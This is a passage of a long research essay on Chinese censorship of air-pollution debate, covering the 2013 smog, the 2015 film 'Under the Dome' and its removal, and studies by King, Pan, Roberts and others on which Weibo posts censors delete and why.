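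New policies followed over the next fourteen months. China Digital Times reported that Beijing's clean-air plan aimed to cut the main pollutants by a modest 2 percent in 2013. In September the State Council issued its most comprehensive plan to date, which included controls on coal. Smog in the north-eastern city of Harbin soon passed the levels that Beijing had recorded in January. In January 2014 the government announced that major polluters would have to publish measurements in near real time, and in March Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution". In *A Chinese Environmental Call to Arms Goes Viral and Then Not*, Elizabeth Economy counts that campaign among the large top-down initiatives that the central government is most comfortable with.

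### Who moved first

The order of events suggests that public pressure led the government to change its position. Chinese officials objected to the embassy's PM2.5 figures in 2009, Weibo users campaigned for official ones in 2011, and the government started publishing them in 2012. The environmentalist Ma Jun, quoted by Freedom House, said in January 2013 that the government had to adjust because people could now spread the information themselves. Xinhua also credited the campaign, although a state news agency has an interest in making the government look responsive.

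Deborah Seligsohn, another contributor to the ChinaFile discussion, thought the leadership had started earlier. She pointed out that the government had been pushing for cleaner air since 2006, and that a state programme had cut sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 14 percent by the end of the five-year plan in 2010. The environment ministry regularly spoke to the press. It also wanted to regulate the petroleum industry, which was politically hard, so it could gain from public anger.

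One account concerns emissions, which the leadership acted on first, and the other concerns information, where the public acted first with the unintended help of a foreign embassy. In 2009 officials were cutting sulphur dioxide while objecting to PM2.5 readings.

Newspapers could cover the smog of January 2013 more openly partly because the leadership had already decided to publish hourly readings, and it would have been awkward to stop them from discussing numbers on government websites. The Party's new leaders, in office since November 2012, had also declared "ecological progress" a priority. Schwabe analyses the smog as a "focusing event", a shock that draws attention to a problem people had put up with. The smog probably explains how fast the government acted afterwards better than why it chose to act.

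Ordinary users had less influence on this debate than accounts of an online victory suggest. Daniel Sui, a geographer at Ohio State University, and two colleagues collected about 250,000 Weibo posts, reposts and comments on air pollution between October 2012 and June 2013. In the Mershon Center's *Fighting Air Pollution in China With Social Media*, Sui says that online pressure did influence the government, but that companies, officials and a few opinion leaders shaped much of the conversation. Businesses used Weibo to profit from the smog, and the government used it to monitor what people said.

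### Why censors may have relaxed

Christopher Cairns, then a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, and Elizabeth Plantan wrote a working paper on microbloggers' discontent over air pollution in 2012. ChinaFile describes Cairns's wider research as a study of "smart censorship" in Hu Jintao's last years, especially how far the state chose to censor celebrity microbloggers, a group that included Pan Shiyi.

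A Cornell project of 2014 and 2015 on the same question, listed in the grants database Grantome, proposed that leaders deliberately loosen censorship when a reform they want, for instance on the environment or corruption, matches what an important group of citizens is demanding. On this theory, allowing complaints lets leaders show middle-class internet users, many of whom distrust the government, that it answers to them. Leaders will sometimes do this even at the risk of street protests. Earlier research had suggested that the government deletes posts that feed protest or damage its credibility, but this could not explain why the authorities loosened control in some crises.

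The researchers planned to measure censorship statistically in raw social media data and to use software to group posts by the feelings they expressed. They also planned to interview journalists, internet professionals, bloggers and officials.

Air pollution in 2012 suits such a test because official policy changed on a known date. If the theory is right, censors should have deleted a smaller share of angry posts about smog after the government adopted the new standard. If censors cared only about protest, the share should have depended on whether the posts encouraged people to gather, regardless of the policy.

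Deletion rates can't establish a motive, however. A fall could mean that leaders had ordered tolerance, that Weibo staff had guessed leaders wanted it, or that staff had more posts than they could handle. Deletion rates also exclude posts that filters block before publication. Leaders may also leave complaints online to monitor them, which is part of the explanation in a large study of Weibo that MediaPost summarised. Interviews can help separate these possibilities, although officials willing to discuss censorship with a foreign university are probably not typical.

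Even so, the theory fits air pollution better than it fits SARS or the contaminated milk. In 2013 the leadership had a programme that local governments and factories were likely to resist, and public complaints put pressure on both.

### What stayed off limits

The firmest limit was on street protest. In 2007 residents of Xiamen, a port in the south-east, demonstrated against a planned factory for paraxylene (PX), a chemical used to make polyester. According to Columbia Journalism Review, reporting on that demonstration did much to shape how the Chinese public saw environmentalism. Later PX projects also met protests, and during one protest local government accounts on Weibo repeatedly posted that PX was no more carcinogenic than coffee.

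In May 2013, less than four months after state media began criticising Beijing's smog, people in the south-western city of Chengdu used social media and text messages to plan a protest against an oil refinery. The authorities learned of the plans through the same channels. They made Saturday 4 May a working day and sent a large police and paramilitary force to the area.

The authorities had some reason to worry about such plans spreading. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, analysed 13.2 billion microblog posts and found that social media spread protests and strikes from city to city between 2009 and 2017, despite censorship. Protest also spread between causes, for example from corruption to the environment. Officials who let people complain about smog could not be sure the complaints would stay on that subject.

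State energy companies were also protected from criticism, although the clearest evidence comes from 2015, when the documentary *Under the Dome* revived the debate about pollution. Pollution Solutions' *Why is China Censoring this Pollution Documentary?* quotes King-wa Fu, who tracks censorship on Weibo, describing the energy sector as "very sensitive". He said posts about the China National Petroleum Corporation began to disappear when users linked the company back to the government. Such companies were probably no easier to criticise in 2013.

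Critics also had to spare the central leadership. The *Global Times* editorial that called for facts also asked readers not to blame the government for pollution and to accept that industry must keep developing. GISWatch observed that around 2012 a story could spread on Chinese microblogs if it was outrageous enough and did not implicate the central government. The PM2.5 campaign stayed within that limit.

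An official could criticise the smog more harshly than an ordinary Weibo user could. Li Junfeng, who headed a state climate research centre, called the pollution "unbearable" and compared China to a smoker who must quit at once or risk lung cancer. ThinkProgress, which quoted him in 2014, reported that Weibo was deleting users' posts critical of the smog. Those deletions, which came about a year or more after January 2013, are the first known restriction on the general debate. The measures in Chengdu came less than four months after January 2013, but they are not counted here because they prevented one gathering and left people free to discuss smog.

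### What publishing the data achieved

The monitoring network kept growing after the worst of the smog had passed. Another 116 cities had joined by the end of October 2013 and 177 more by November 2014, bringing the total to 367. Because cities joined at different times, researchers can compare those that had just begun publishing readings with those that had not, and so separate the effect of the information from national trends.

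The best evidence that publicity itself matters is a field experiment that researchers at the University of Chicago and other institutions published in 2022. They compared public appeals about polluting factories, posted on Weibo, with private ones made through government hotlines or sent to officials or the polluters. The South China Morning Post reported that the public appeals cut violations by as much as 62 percent and the private ones by 24 percent, even when the content was the same. The difference must therefore have come from other people being able to read the public appeals. The researchers' summary, VoxChina's *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution*, concludes that local governments feel accountable to opinion that everyone can see.

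These appeals stayed well within the limits on the debate because they were requests for regulators to enforce existing rules at particular factories. The experiment therefore shows that narrow criticism can work, but it provides little evidence about what would happen to someone who blamed national policy.

It is harder to establish how much public debate cleaned the air, since controls on coal would have reduced pollution anyway. One study, described in Science Trends' *How Public Opinion Affects Air Quality*, found that public opinion helped reduce PM2.5 and PM10 but had less effect on other pollutants, perhaps because officials worked hardest on the measurements the public was watching.

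The air improved. PM2.5 fell by 15 to 20 percent in 2015, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute, and TechNode (2019) credited China with significant progress against smog, though the government's campaign appeared to slow in 2018. Aunan, Hansen and Wang reviewed the data up to about 2017 in *Introduction* and still judged the situation dire in many places.

People kept discussing air pollution, though less freely in some years than in others. In 2016 Jason Ng, who studies Chinese censorship, told the USC institute that the environment "used to be" a fairly safe topic online. But The Japan Times (2022) found that residents still had plenty of room to criticise polluters on social media, nine years after the smog of January 2013 and during a harsher crackdown on political dissent.

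## 2015 to 2017: The documentary "Under the Dome"

On 28 February 2015 Chai Jing, one of China's best-known television journalists, released "Under the Dome" (穹顶之下), a film about smog. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, posted it on its website, and the environment minister thanked her for making it. Within two days Chinese sites had counted about 100 million views, and within a week the central propaganda department had ordered video sites to delete it. By then people had been discussing smog fairly freely for two years, so the case shows how far a critic with good official connections could push a debate that was already open.

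### What the film argues

Chai began in radio as a student in the mid-1990s and joined state broadcaster China Central Television in 2001. China Digital Times' *Chai Jing* credits her early reputation to her coverage of SARS and the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. She left the broadcaster around the time her daughter was born with a benign tumour that needed surgery. In a *People's Daily* interview for the film's release, excerpted in Docuseek's *Under the Dome*, she says she began by asking what smog was, where it came from and what people should do about it. She spent a year on the answers and, by her own account, about $160,000 of her book earnings.

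The film is an illustrated lecture of about 100 minutes that Chai gives to a studio audience. Much of it concerns coal, but the most pointed part concerns oil. A committee dominated by veterans of the state oil industry set China's fuel standards, and its chairman tells Chai that nobody should appoint members who don't understand refining. The environmental authorities had no vote, according to an essay by Yaxue Cao published by the Independent Chinese PEN Center (2015). The oil companies had no serious competitors, so they had little reason to pay for cleaner fuel. Carmakers used the dirty fuel as an excuse, arguing that emission controls were pointless without better petrol and that any company that fitted them would lose out to rivals that cheated.

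Chai's other main argument is that nobody enforces the law. The air pollution law leaves enforcement to whichever departments have "the legal right of supervision", without naming them, so she called the likely ones. According to VICE's *Why the Chinese Government Made an Environmental Documentary Vanish*, the environment ministry thought the responsibility lay elsewhere, the industry ministry was sure it did, and the quality inspection agency said all three should be responsible. Late-night spikes in Beijing's pollution led Chai to investigate the trucks that enter the city after dark. In one scene, inspectors stop a truck that has an emissions certificate but no emission controls. The officer says he can't fine the driver because the truck is carrying eggs, milk and cooking oil, which count as essential supplies.

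Chai wanted competition in the oil industry and regulators with real powers, and she asked viewers to report polluters by calling 12369, an official hotline. She did not ask for political change. Her friend Yuan Ling, also an investigative journalist, told the New York Times that she had cut a section blaming the smog on China's political system and model of development from a longer version. She had also sent interview material to a committee of the legislature and to a government team working on oil and gas reform, and both gave her comments, according to the newspaper's report, reprinted as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *China blocks web access to documentary on nation's air pollution*. In the ChinaFile discussion, the journalist Chang Ping pointed out that Chai never told her audience that the US embassy had introduced the Chinese public to PM2.5.

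Some of the film's science was imprecise. Angel Hsu and Deborah Seligsohn, who admired the film, noted in the same discussion that fine particles do most of their harm through heart disease, while smoking causes most lung cancer in China. Seligsohn also thought that Chai overstated what washing coal could achieve. But she defended Chai on the point critics found easiest to attack, because Chai never claims that smog caused her daughter's tumour.

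### From release to removal

On **Saturday 28 February**, *People's Daily* Online published the film together with its interview, and Youku, Tencent and other video sites carried it too. China Digital Times (2015) lists a leaked order under the same date, which told all media to stop promoting the film and to regulate online opinion about it. If that is the date of either the order or the leak, the order was issued no later than the day of the release. But China Digital Times published the order when the film already had more than 100 million views, probably a day or two after the release, and may have used the release date instead. Either way, officials were trying to contain the film almost from the start.

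On Sunday 1 March, Chen Jining, an environmental scientist who had become environment minister two days earlier, praised the film at his first press conference. He said he had texted Chai to thank her, and compared the film to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, which helped start the American environmental movement. The same day, propaganda authorities told media outlets to stop covering the film and to take down existing articles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The New Republic's *China's Version of "An Inconvenient Truth" Went Viral*. A report carried by GantNews says the film vanished from the home pages of major websites about 24 hours after its release.

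On Monday 2 March, China Daily's website ran a cheerful item that used the film for a vocabulary lesson in English and Chinese, so at least one state outlet was still covering it.

**Tuesday 3 March.** China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2015) lists two more orders under this date. The central propaganda department issued the first through its Shanghai counterpart. It told all media to end coverage of the film and of Chai, and told platforms to delete posts that used the film to question or attack the government. The order got the film's title wrong. In the second, Beijing's internet office gave websites until 9 p.m. to remove the film from their home pages and apps, and said it would check in five minutes. The office asked them to act quickly "once again", which suggests that some sites had ignored an earlier request.

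On **Thursday 5 March**, the National People's Congress, China's legislature, opened its annual session. By then *People's Daily* had taken down its pages on the film, according to Legal Planet's *On China's Remarkable Viral Air Pollution Video* (2015).

**Friday 6 March.** Another order, also leaked to China Digital Times, told video sites to delete the film. It reminded journalists to register their Weibo and WeChat accounts with the authorities and threatened severe punishment for posts that broke the rules. By that afternoon the film was gone from the main sites. Gan's *'Under the Dome' pollution documentary blocked on Chinese websites* lists Youku, Sohu, LeTV and the *People's Daily* portal.

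On **Saturday 7 March**, Chen gave another press conference. He promised more transparency, did not mention the film, and ignored the raised hands of foreign reporters who wanted to ask about it.

The accounts disagree most about when the authorities told the press to stop. The Wall Street Journal dates the order to 1 March and the New York Times to early that week, while the leaked text is dated 3 March. There were probably at least two orders, a mild one against promotion on 28 February or 1 March and a complete ban by 3 March. The order the Journal described sounds like the complete ban, which may have reached some newsrooms on 1 March and leaked on 3 March. If so, China Daily's item of 2 March came from an office that had not yet received the ban or did not think it applied to a language lesson.

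The date of the film's removal is more certain, and the film stayed online for six days. Some accounts give the date as 7 March, when much of the world read the news, and one wrongly says the removal came several weeks after the release. The first known restriction, which is the measure used for the other cases, came within about a day of the release.

### How many people watched

Reported audiences range from 100 million to more than 300 million, depending mostly on when people counted and what they included. By 2 March the film had 17 million views on Youku alone and about 100 million across several sites. AFP's *Smog documentary blocked by China after becoming viral hit* (2015) gives 155 million for the first day, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts. By the end of the week most reports gave 200 million, and Dialogue Earth gave more than 300 million.

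Some of these totals combine the full film with short clips. Edwards (2015), in *300 million clicks*, also points out that sites counted clicks, so nobody knows how many people watched the film or finished it. The popular claim that one in three Chinese internet users had seen some of it comes from dividing 200 million views by about 600 million users, which assumes that each view came from a different person. If a typical viewer opened one clip and then the full film, the proportion would be one in six, or around 100 million people. No earlier independent film on a sensitive subject in China is known to have come close to even that number.

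Bates College's *China's social-media censors quicker than previously thought, Auer's research reveals* (2015) also gives a figure of nearly 300 million, but for mentions of the film on Weibo. Someone may have mistaken mentions for views.

### What censors deleted and what they left

Weiboscope, a project at the University of Hong Kong, follows about 350,000 popular Weibo accounts and records which posts disappear. King-wa Fu, who runs it, found that 15 percent of the deleted posts it recorded on 1 and 2 March contained at least one of the terms Chai Jing, smog, blue sky, dome, air, or CNPC (China National Petroleum Corporation). Quartz's *China is letting people talk about a popular pollution documentary* took this as evidence that people could say what they liked as long as they didn't blame the central government.

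The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covers only the posts that censors deleted, not those they left up. Suppose that Weiboscope caught 1,000 deleted posts, 150 of which contained these terms. If the same accounts had published another 1,500 posts about the film that stayed up, the censors would have removed about 9 percent, but with another 150,000 the share would fall to 0.1 percent. Words like "air" will also have picked up posts on other subjects, and Fu attributed part of that week's rise in deletions to the approaching Congress.

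Fu and Matthew Auer, an environmental policy scholar at Bates College, examined the deleted posts for the magazine *Index on Censorship*. *Social-media messages in China censored, new research reveals* (2015) reports their finding that censors were removing hundreds of posts on 1 and 2 March, days before the film came down. The censors deleted photographs of people demonstrating against pollution, and posts that condemned the state, soon after users posted them. The demonstrators' placards asked only for less haze, which officials also said they wanted, so Auer and Fu concluded that the censors objected to the act of demonstrating. Auer later saw European press reports that people in the deleted photographs were among those arrested, but he did not investigate the arrests himself.

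Censors also removed many posts that were merely sarcastic, a kind Auer says they often leave alone. One user predicted that if the smog ever cleared, it would be because of a depression, not good government. Another, after two clear days in a row, wrote that "all the blowhards" were gathering in Beijing. The approaching gathering probably explains these deletions. Fear of protest does not, because neither post was likely to start one.

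Bates College says the deletions began before the first censorship order. This is true only if the order listed under 28 February was issued later than that date. If the date is right, the platform's staff were following an instruction to regulate opinion, and they applied it much more strictly than its mild wording required.

Much of the discussion survived the film's removal. On 7 March, the day after the film disappeared, AFP found that discussion of it was still open on Chinese social networks and that Weibo users were complaining about the censorship. Two days later, China Digital Times' *Sensitive Words* (2015) reported that a Weibo search for the film's title returned nothing, but a search for Chai Jing's name returned results. The top result was a post in which a media trade magazine asked whether "Under the Dome" had been banned.

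Weibo had also blocked searches that combined "smog" with "APEC". In November 2014 Beijing had cleared its air for a week to host a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, and people called the result "APEC blue". Any mention of it implied that the government could clean the air when it wanted to impress foreigners. That criticism is sharper than any in the film, which mostly portrays officials who want to act but can't.

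### Why the film disappeared

The stated reason for the order of 3 March was that the legislature and the advisory body that meets alongside it were about to convene, and media were to concentrate on them and prevent the "dilution" of their topics. This is plausible, because censors usually tighten control before the Congress, as they had in 2003. Economy argued at the time that if the aim was only to protect the meetings, the film should be back online by the middle of March. It did not come back. The Congress explains the timing of the orders well, but something else must explain why they became permanent.

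The size of the audience is one possible explanation. The orders became stricter as the audience grew, from an instruction not to promote the film to a ban on coverage and then to deletion. Zhan Jiang, a professor of journalism in Beijing, thought officials had waited through the week to see what would happen. Yao Bo, a popular news commentator, thought the film had caught the censors off guard and that they had reacted slightly late, as usual. He said the film avoided questioning the political system, but people commenting on it had started to. Gan reported that messages calling for rallies against local pollution that weekend were also circulating, though not all of them could be verified. Officials who were relaxed about the film might well have worried about these messages.

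This explanation fits the sequence of events better than any other, but it would also fit almost any sequence ending in a ban, because nobody outside the propaganda department knows how many views would have been acceptable.

Many people suspected that the oil companies were behind the ban, but no evidence has emerged that they asked for it. The industry had plenty to lose. Wan Zhanxiang, an oil company official, wrote that Chai perhaps didn't "have enough brains". (Dialogue Earth places him at Sinopec and IEEE Spectrum's *Censors Take On China's Silent Spring Moment* at CNPC, the two largest state oil companies.) Cao Xianghong, who chaired the fuel standards committee, told reporters during the political meetings that it was wrong to call China's progress on fuel quality too slow, the South China Morning Post reported. Such anger does not show that the companies could give orders to the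 propaganda department.

The orders did not favour the industry much either. The Chinese text of the 3 March order also bans reports of what various departments and organisations were saying about the film, which would cover both the oil companies' attacks and the ministry's praise. *Global Times* had to drop articles on both sides. However, the ban did not block every response from the industry. On 12 March, when most readers could no longer watch the film, China Daily (2015) named it and its charges in an article that carried Sinopec's reply that the company could make cleaner fuel but governments set the standards.

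Other observers saw a dispute among officials. Environment ministry staff had helped Chai and appeared on camera lamenting their lack of power. A planning official also spoke to her, with his voice disguised. After the release, some of the officials thanked in the credits told Dialogue Earth that they were under pressure because people now assumed they supported her. This strongly suggests that parts of the state wanted different things. Edwards goes further and sees a factional struggle in which the film was timed to strengthen the environmental agencies against companies like Sinopec.

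Isabel Hilton, who founded the website that became Dialogue Earth, had a calmer reading. Writing in the ChinaFile discussion before the film came down, she described the project as officially approved and carefully timed to build support for policies the government had already developed. She expected the authorities to "calibrate" the response rather than suppress it. Edwards objects that cleaner air was popular anyway, so the leadership had no need to risk a film that might make people question the whole model of development. The deletion also counts against Hilton's reading, although a plan that went wrong would look much the same from outside. An expatriate environmentalist in Beijing told VICE that the plan did go wrong. By this account, the government had wanted something unofficial to point to before announcing a policy, and then lost control of the story.

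Yao Bo rejected the idea of infighting among senior leaders. Yuan Ling said the ministry could not have risked planning the release to influence the Congress, and called that claim a conspiracy theory. Yuan was protecting a friend, but he is probably right that the ministry had no grand plan, and officials can help a sympathetic reporter without one.

The most likely explanation combines several of these. Officials with a grievance against the oil industry helped Chai, and nobody senior enough objected in advance. The film then drew a far larger audience than anyone had expected, a few days before the annual session of the National People's Congress, the most closely guarded two weeks in the political calendar. How much the oil companies contributed is the least certain part.

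### A ministry's opening inside a larger one

Who opened the debate matters because, as the SARS case showed, lower officials respond very differently to a ministry than to the Party's top leaders. Some evidence suggests that the leadership did. *People's Daily* belongs to the Central Committee, and its website would not normally publish an investigation of state companies without approval. The oil industry was also a safer target than usual, because the leadership's anti-corruption campaign had reached it and a court had jailed Liu Tienan, a former head of the National Energy Administration, for bribery in 2014. Ian Johnson, an American journalist who had reported on pollution in Hebei, saw the film as the final proof that the Party was serious about smog.

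The evidence for a narrower opening is stronger. The most senior official known to have praised the film was a minister on his third day in the job. Economy called him a political novice who had perhaps got ahead of the rest of the leadership. He dropped the subject within a week. His ministry had no authority over the propaganda department, just as the health ministry had none over the army's hospitals in 2003. Hilton had said that Premier Li Keqiang's address to the Congress on 5 March would be a perfect time to acknowledge the film. The order to delete the film came on 6 March.

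The ministry had reason to want public criticism. Alex Wang, a specialist in Chinese environmental law, explains on Legal Planet that regulators had found top-down targets unreliable because local officials dodged them or falsified the data. Regulators hoped citizens could act as "fire alarms" by reporting violations that inspectors missed, so a film that urged 100 million people to call the complaints line was very useful to them. But complaints helped the ministry only when they were about a particular factory, and the propaganda department had to consider what would happen if people everywhere complained at once.

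The leadership's endorsement of smog as a subject did not protect the film, the most thorough treatment of it. The leadership had opened the subject in 2013 and 2014, and it remained open. On 6 March, the day the censors removed the film, Xi told legislators that he would punish polluters with "an iron hand". But a ministry and a newspaper's website had also opened a narrower debate, about why the state could not control its own companies, and that debate closed in a week.

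Edwards compares the film with *River Elegy*, a 1988 television series that criticised Chinese tradition and argued for reform. State television showed it twice, and the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, was sympathetic to it. The authorities suppressed it only after Zhao's fall in 1989, when hardliners blamed it for the protests, and several of its writers fled the country. Zhao's backing had kept the series, which was far more radical than the film, in circulation for about a year, but it also made the consequences much worse once he had gone.

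### After March 2015

Chai said almost nothing in public during the week of the film's release and turned down many interview requests. *Time* put her on its 2015 list of the hundred most influential people, according to the Association for Asian Studies. A reporter in Shanghai was suspended from work after posting one of the propaganda orders on Weibo, according to China Digital Times.

The film's effects are hard to establish. Forbes reported that shares in some Chinese companies rose to the daily trading limit on the first Monday after its release, presumably because investors expected tougher rules to bring environmental firms more business. Its effect on viewers is less clear. Hilton doubted that it had told them much they didn't know and thought they were responding to somebody who put their own fears into words. Any rise in concern after the film has to be measured against the interest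 that already existed. A monitoring group attached to *China Youth Daily* had found that in 2014 the environment overtook corruption as the most discussed topic online, with smog the most discussed part of it.

Environmental policy continued in the direction it had already taken, and the leadership adopted much of what Chai had asked for while not allowing people to watch her film. A tougher environmental protection law, which allowed some established organisations to sue polluters, had come into force on 1 January 2015. The legislature had also published a draft revision of the air pollution law and opened it to public comment until 29 January, a month before the film appeared. Neither can be credited to Chai. In 2017 Xi spoke at length about the environment at the Party's congress, and the Party wrote the subject into its constitution.

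Discussion of smog became more tightly controlled. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin Issue No. 111 January 2016* (2016) examined 75 leaked orders from 2015 that told media to delete, ignore or play down something. Five concerned "Under the Dome". Health and safety, a category that includes pollution, was the most common subject with 21 orders, up from third in a similar count for late 2012 to early 2014. Freedom House treats this comparison with caution because the leaks are a small sample. The central propaganda department numbered one of its September 2015 orders 320 for that year, so even if every leaked order had come from that department, more than three-quarters of its orders would have stayed secret.

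On 1 December 2015, when Beijing's air quality index was 580, a lawyer posted a photograph of blurred buildings on Weibo and congratulated the United Nations climate conference then meeting in Paris. The post contained no demand and named no official, but censors removed it after about 50 minutes, according to China Media Project. Xi had attended the conference's opening the day before, which may be why they removed such a mild joke. In January 2013, by contrast, newspapers had been free to publish much harsher comments about Beijing's air.

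There is less evidence for the next two years. By 2016 Jason Ng was already describing the environment as a topic that had been safe to discuss. About half as many propaganda orders leaked in 2017 as in 2015. A good share of them still concerned health and safety, but it is unknown how many dealt with smog, or how many other orders about smog never leaked.

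## 2012 to 2021: Researchers test what censors delete and why

Censors removed photographs of people demonstrating against smog in the same week that a minister praised "Under the Dome", a film about smog. Two years earlier, the political scientists King, Pan and Roberts (2013) had offered an explanation in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They argued that Chinese censors care less about what people say about the government than about whether they might gather. Other researchers tested that claim over much of the following decade with planted posts, leaked logs and matched pairs of articles, and their results partly support it.

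### Downloading posts before censors read them

Gary King, a professor at Harvard, and his doctoral students Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used software to collect posts before human censors could delete them. A post that got past a site's filters appeared at once, and a censor usually read it within a day. The team's software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, then kept checking which had been deleted. Deletions were easy to recognise because a notice appeared on the page.

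The researchers chose 85 subjects and ranked them in advance as high, middle or low in political sensitivity. Food safety, pollution and Xi Jinping were in the middle group. They collected about 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of 127,000. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts overall, but the ranking predicted deletion poorly. The rate was 24 percent for the most sensitive subjects, 17 percent for the middle group and 16 percent for the least sensitive, which included a television talent show.

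The events behind the posts predicted deletion much better. Most subjects get little online discussion until something sets off a burst of posts. The team found 87 bursts, identified the event that caused each one, and asked whether that event had *collective action potential*. The term generally means the likelihood that a post will help people gather or act together offline. King and colleagues judged the event instead of the post because they wanted a rule that different people would apply in the same way. An event qualified if it involved an offline protest or crowd, concerned somebody who had organised protests before, or stirred the kind of nationalism that had led to protests before.

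For each burst, they subtracted the percentage of posts deleted at other times from the percentage deleted during the burst. If censors normally remove 4 percent of posts about a town but 40 percent in the week of a riot there, the difference is 36 points. The difference averaged 27 points for events with collective action potential and slightly below zero for government policies and ordinary news.

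Next, the researchers compared posts that attacked the state with posts that defended it. They looked at three events with collective action potential: Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou over housing demolition. Censors deleted about 80 percent of the posts on each side, including one that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's work on compensation. They deleted about 10 percent of posts on the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, again on each side. One post that stayed online accused officials in Yulin, Shaanxi province, of greed and keeping mistresses.

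Some heavily censored subjects weren't political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, crowds in Zhejiang province went out to buy iodised salt because of a rumour that it protects against radiation, and censors deleted posts about this. On a local website in Wenzhou, they removed every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmentalist who had the central government's backing and had founded an organisation with more than 400 members. Zhao Lianhai would have met the same criterion because he organised the parents of children poisoned by infant formula.

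Pornography and criticism of censorship did not fit the pattern. Censors deleted both at high rates whether or not there was a burst. Chinese newspapers had to respect the same limit when they covered SARS and the contaminated milk.

### Posts written for an experiment

Many sites hold suspicious posts for review before publishing them, and outsiders never see the ones they reject. In 2013 King, Pan and Roberts therefore wrote posts of their own, as they report in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including the three largest microblogs and the leading blog hosts. Between April and July, their assistants wrote 1,200 unique short posts. Some were about events with collective action potential, such as a land dispute in the village of Panxu, where residents had taken the local Party secretary captive. Others were about matters like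 fines for driving through yellow lights. The researchers randomly assigned the event each post discussed and the side it took.

Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the writer supported or opposed the government made no measurable difference.

Two-thirds of the sites held back at least some posts for review. Together they held 40 percent of the team's submissions, and 63 percent of those never appeared. The filtering software was inaccurate. On one anti-corruption policy, it held more posts in favour of the government than against it, because supporters used the word "corruption" more often. Sites run by the government relied on such filters most, apparently because an employee who let a protest post through could lose his job.

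The team also set up its own discussion site, closed to the public, so that it could ask the software company's support staff how to censor the site. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users and offered a wide choice of methods. King and colleagues think this variety explains why earlier researchers had found inconsistent lists of banned words.

They then tested the limits of the theory. Censors were no more likely to delete posts about a large march in Hong Kong, or about an online campaign over a headteacher who had taken six schoolgirls to a hotel, than posts on ordinary policies. In December 2013 Xi queued for steamed buns in a Beijing shop, and users used the visit to argue about house prices, corruption and the lack of elections. Of some 82,000 posts, censors removed about 18 percent of those that criticized Xi and 14 percent of those that supported him, a difference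 within the margin of error. They also removed 21 percent of posts that only described the visit. All three rates are above the 10 percent that the earlier study found for policy debates, so censors may have checked posts naming Xi more closely, whether or not they criticized him.

Neither study could measure the effect of arrests, threats or the silence that follows them. The planted posts also came from new accounts and were meant not to stand out, so the experiment shows only how censors treat unknown users.

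### Criticism that officials had asked for

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) raised the objection that matters most for official openings. They pointed out that many of the critical posts in the 2011 data coincided with official consultations, in which the government had asked the public to comment on draft policies. The original study had therefore mixed solicited and unsolicited criticism.

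An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose users write 1,000 critical posts about policy. Of these, 700 respond to a consultation, and censors delete 5 percent of them, or 35. The other 300 are uninvited, and censors delete 22 percent of them, or 66. The overall deletion rate is about 10 percent. If censors delete supportive posts at the same rate, criticism appears to carry no penalty, even though uninvited critical posts are more than four times as likely to be deleted as invited ones.

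Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the original team's aggregate data and studied censorship directives. They concluded that the claim should be kept but made more cautiously. The 2014 experiment addresses part of their objection, since it included topics on which ministries don't consult the public, such as a stock market crash and a rape case involving an army performer's son. But it covered only eight policy and news events in one spring and summer.

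Censorship also seems to depend on what people criticise. Shao (2018) ran a survey experiment with about 60 Chinese media professionals that separated complaints about public services from challenges to the Party's right to rule. Participants were inclined to tolerate complaints about services and block challenges to the Party, and they were far more likely to censor an item when it combined the two. The sample is small, and people may not do at work what they say in a survey. But the result would explain why Chai Jing cut a section about the political system from her film, and why the censors became stricter once viewers began making the missing argument themselves.

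### The speaker and the details

The leaked Weibo logs, which the Committee to Protect Journalists obtained, let researchers study orders as well as deletions. In *Who not what*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) examined the 2012 logs to find out when managers told staff to report a user to the authorities. The best predictor was wording about the user's influence. Extreme language, high repost counts and "inciting" content also made a report more likely. Whether the subject was a protest, the government or local corruption made no significant difference.

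In March 2012, for example, users were spreading a claim that the television presenter Yang Lan had become an American citizen. The night shift was told to delete posts by small users and report posts by big ones. The claim was not going to cause street protests. Gallagher and Miller think the authorities worried about how it would look if a rich, well-connected patriot had wanted a way out of China.

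The logs also contain evidence against the strict version of the earlier theory, in which censors remove everything about a collective action event. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou in August 2012, Weibo let the news circulate. It hid only posts that incited people or appealed to other cities, and told staff to report whoever wrote them first.

Official training manuals explain the interest in influence: officials have less need to manage millions of users if they can manage the few who write the most widely shared posts. One manual counted 7,584 posts that had been reposted more than 500 times during some 30 online controversies in 2011 and 2012, and found that 305 users had written two-thirds of them. Several manuals recommend trying first to win such people over by holding meetings, inviting them to visit major public projects and asking for their suggestions. The closure of the joke app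 Neihan Duanzi in 2018 fits this concern with rival followings. Its users rarely discussed politics, but they had begun meeting offline and recognising each other by honking their car horns in code.

King-wa Fu, who runs Weiboscope, and his colleague Yun Tai collected 4,560 articles from 751 public accounts on WeChat. They matched each censored article with a similar one that had survived, keeping the author and subject as constant as they could. Fu (2021) reports in *A Systematic Analysis of Social Media Censorship in China* that articles were more likely to be censored if they contained more of certain specific terms, such as company names, dates, officials or universities. Articles that signalled conflict, at home or with other countries, were also more likely to be censored.

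Fu explains this with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two strangers who have to meet in New York without agreeing on a place will probably both go to Grand Central Station, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such a place a focal point. A sentence like "some dairies add chemicals to milk" gives readers no particular company to focus on, but if it names Sanlu, thousands of readers know what to be angry about and that others are angry too. Even an article that took the government's side in the trade dispute with the United States could disappear, presumably because it gave readers the same focal point.

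### Which results can be reconciled

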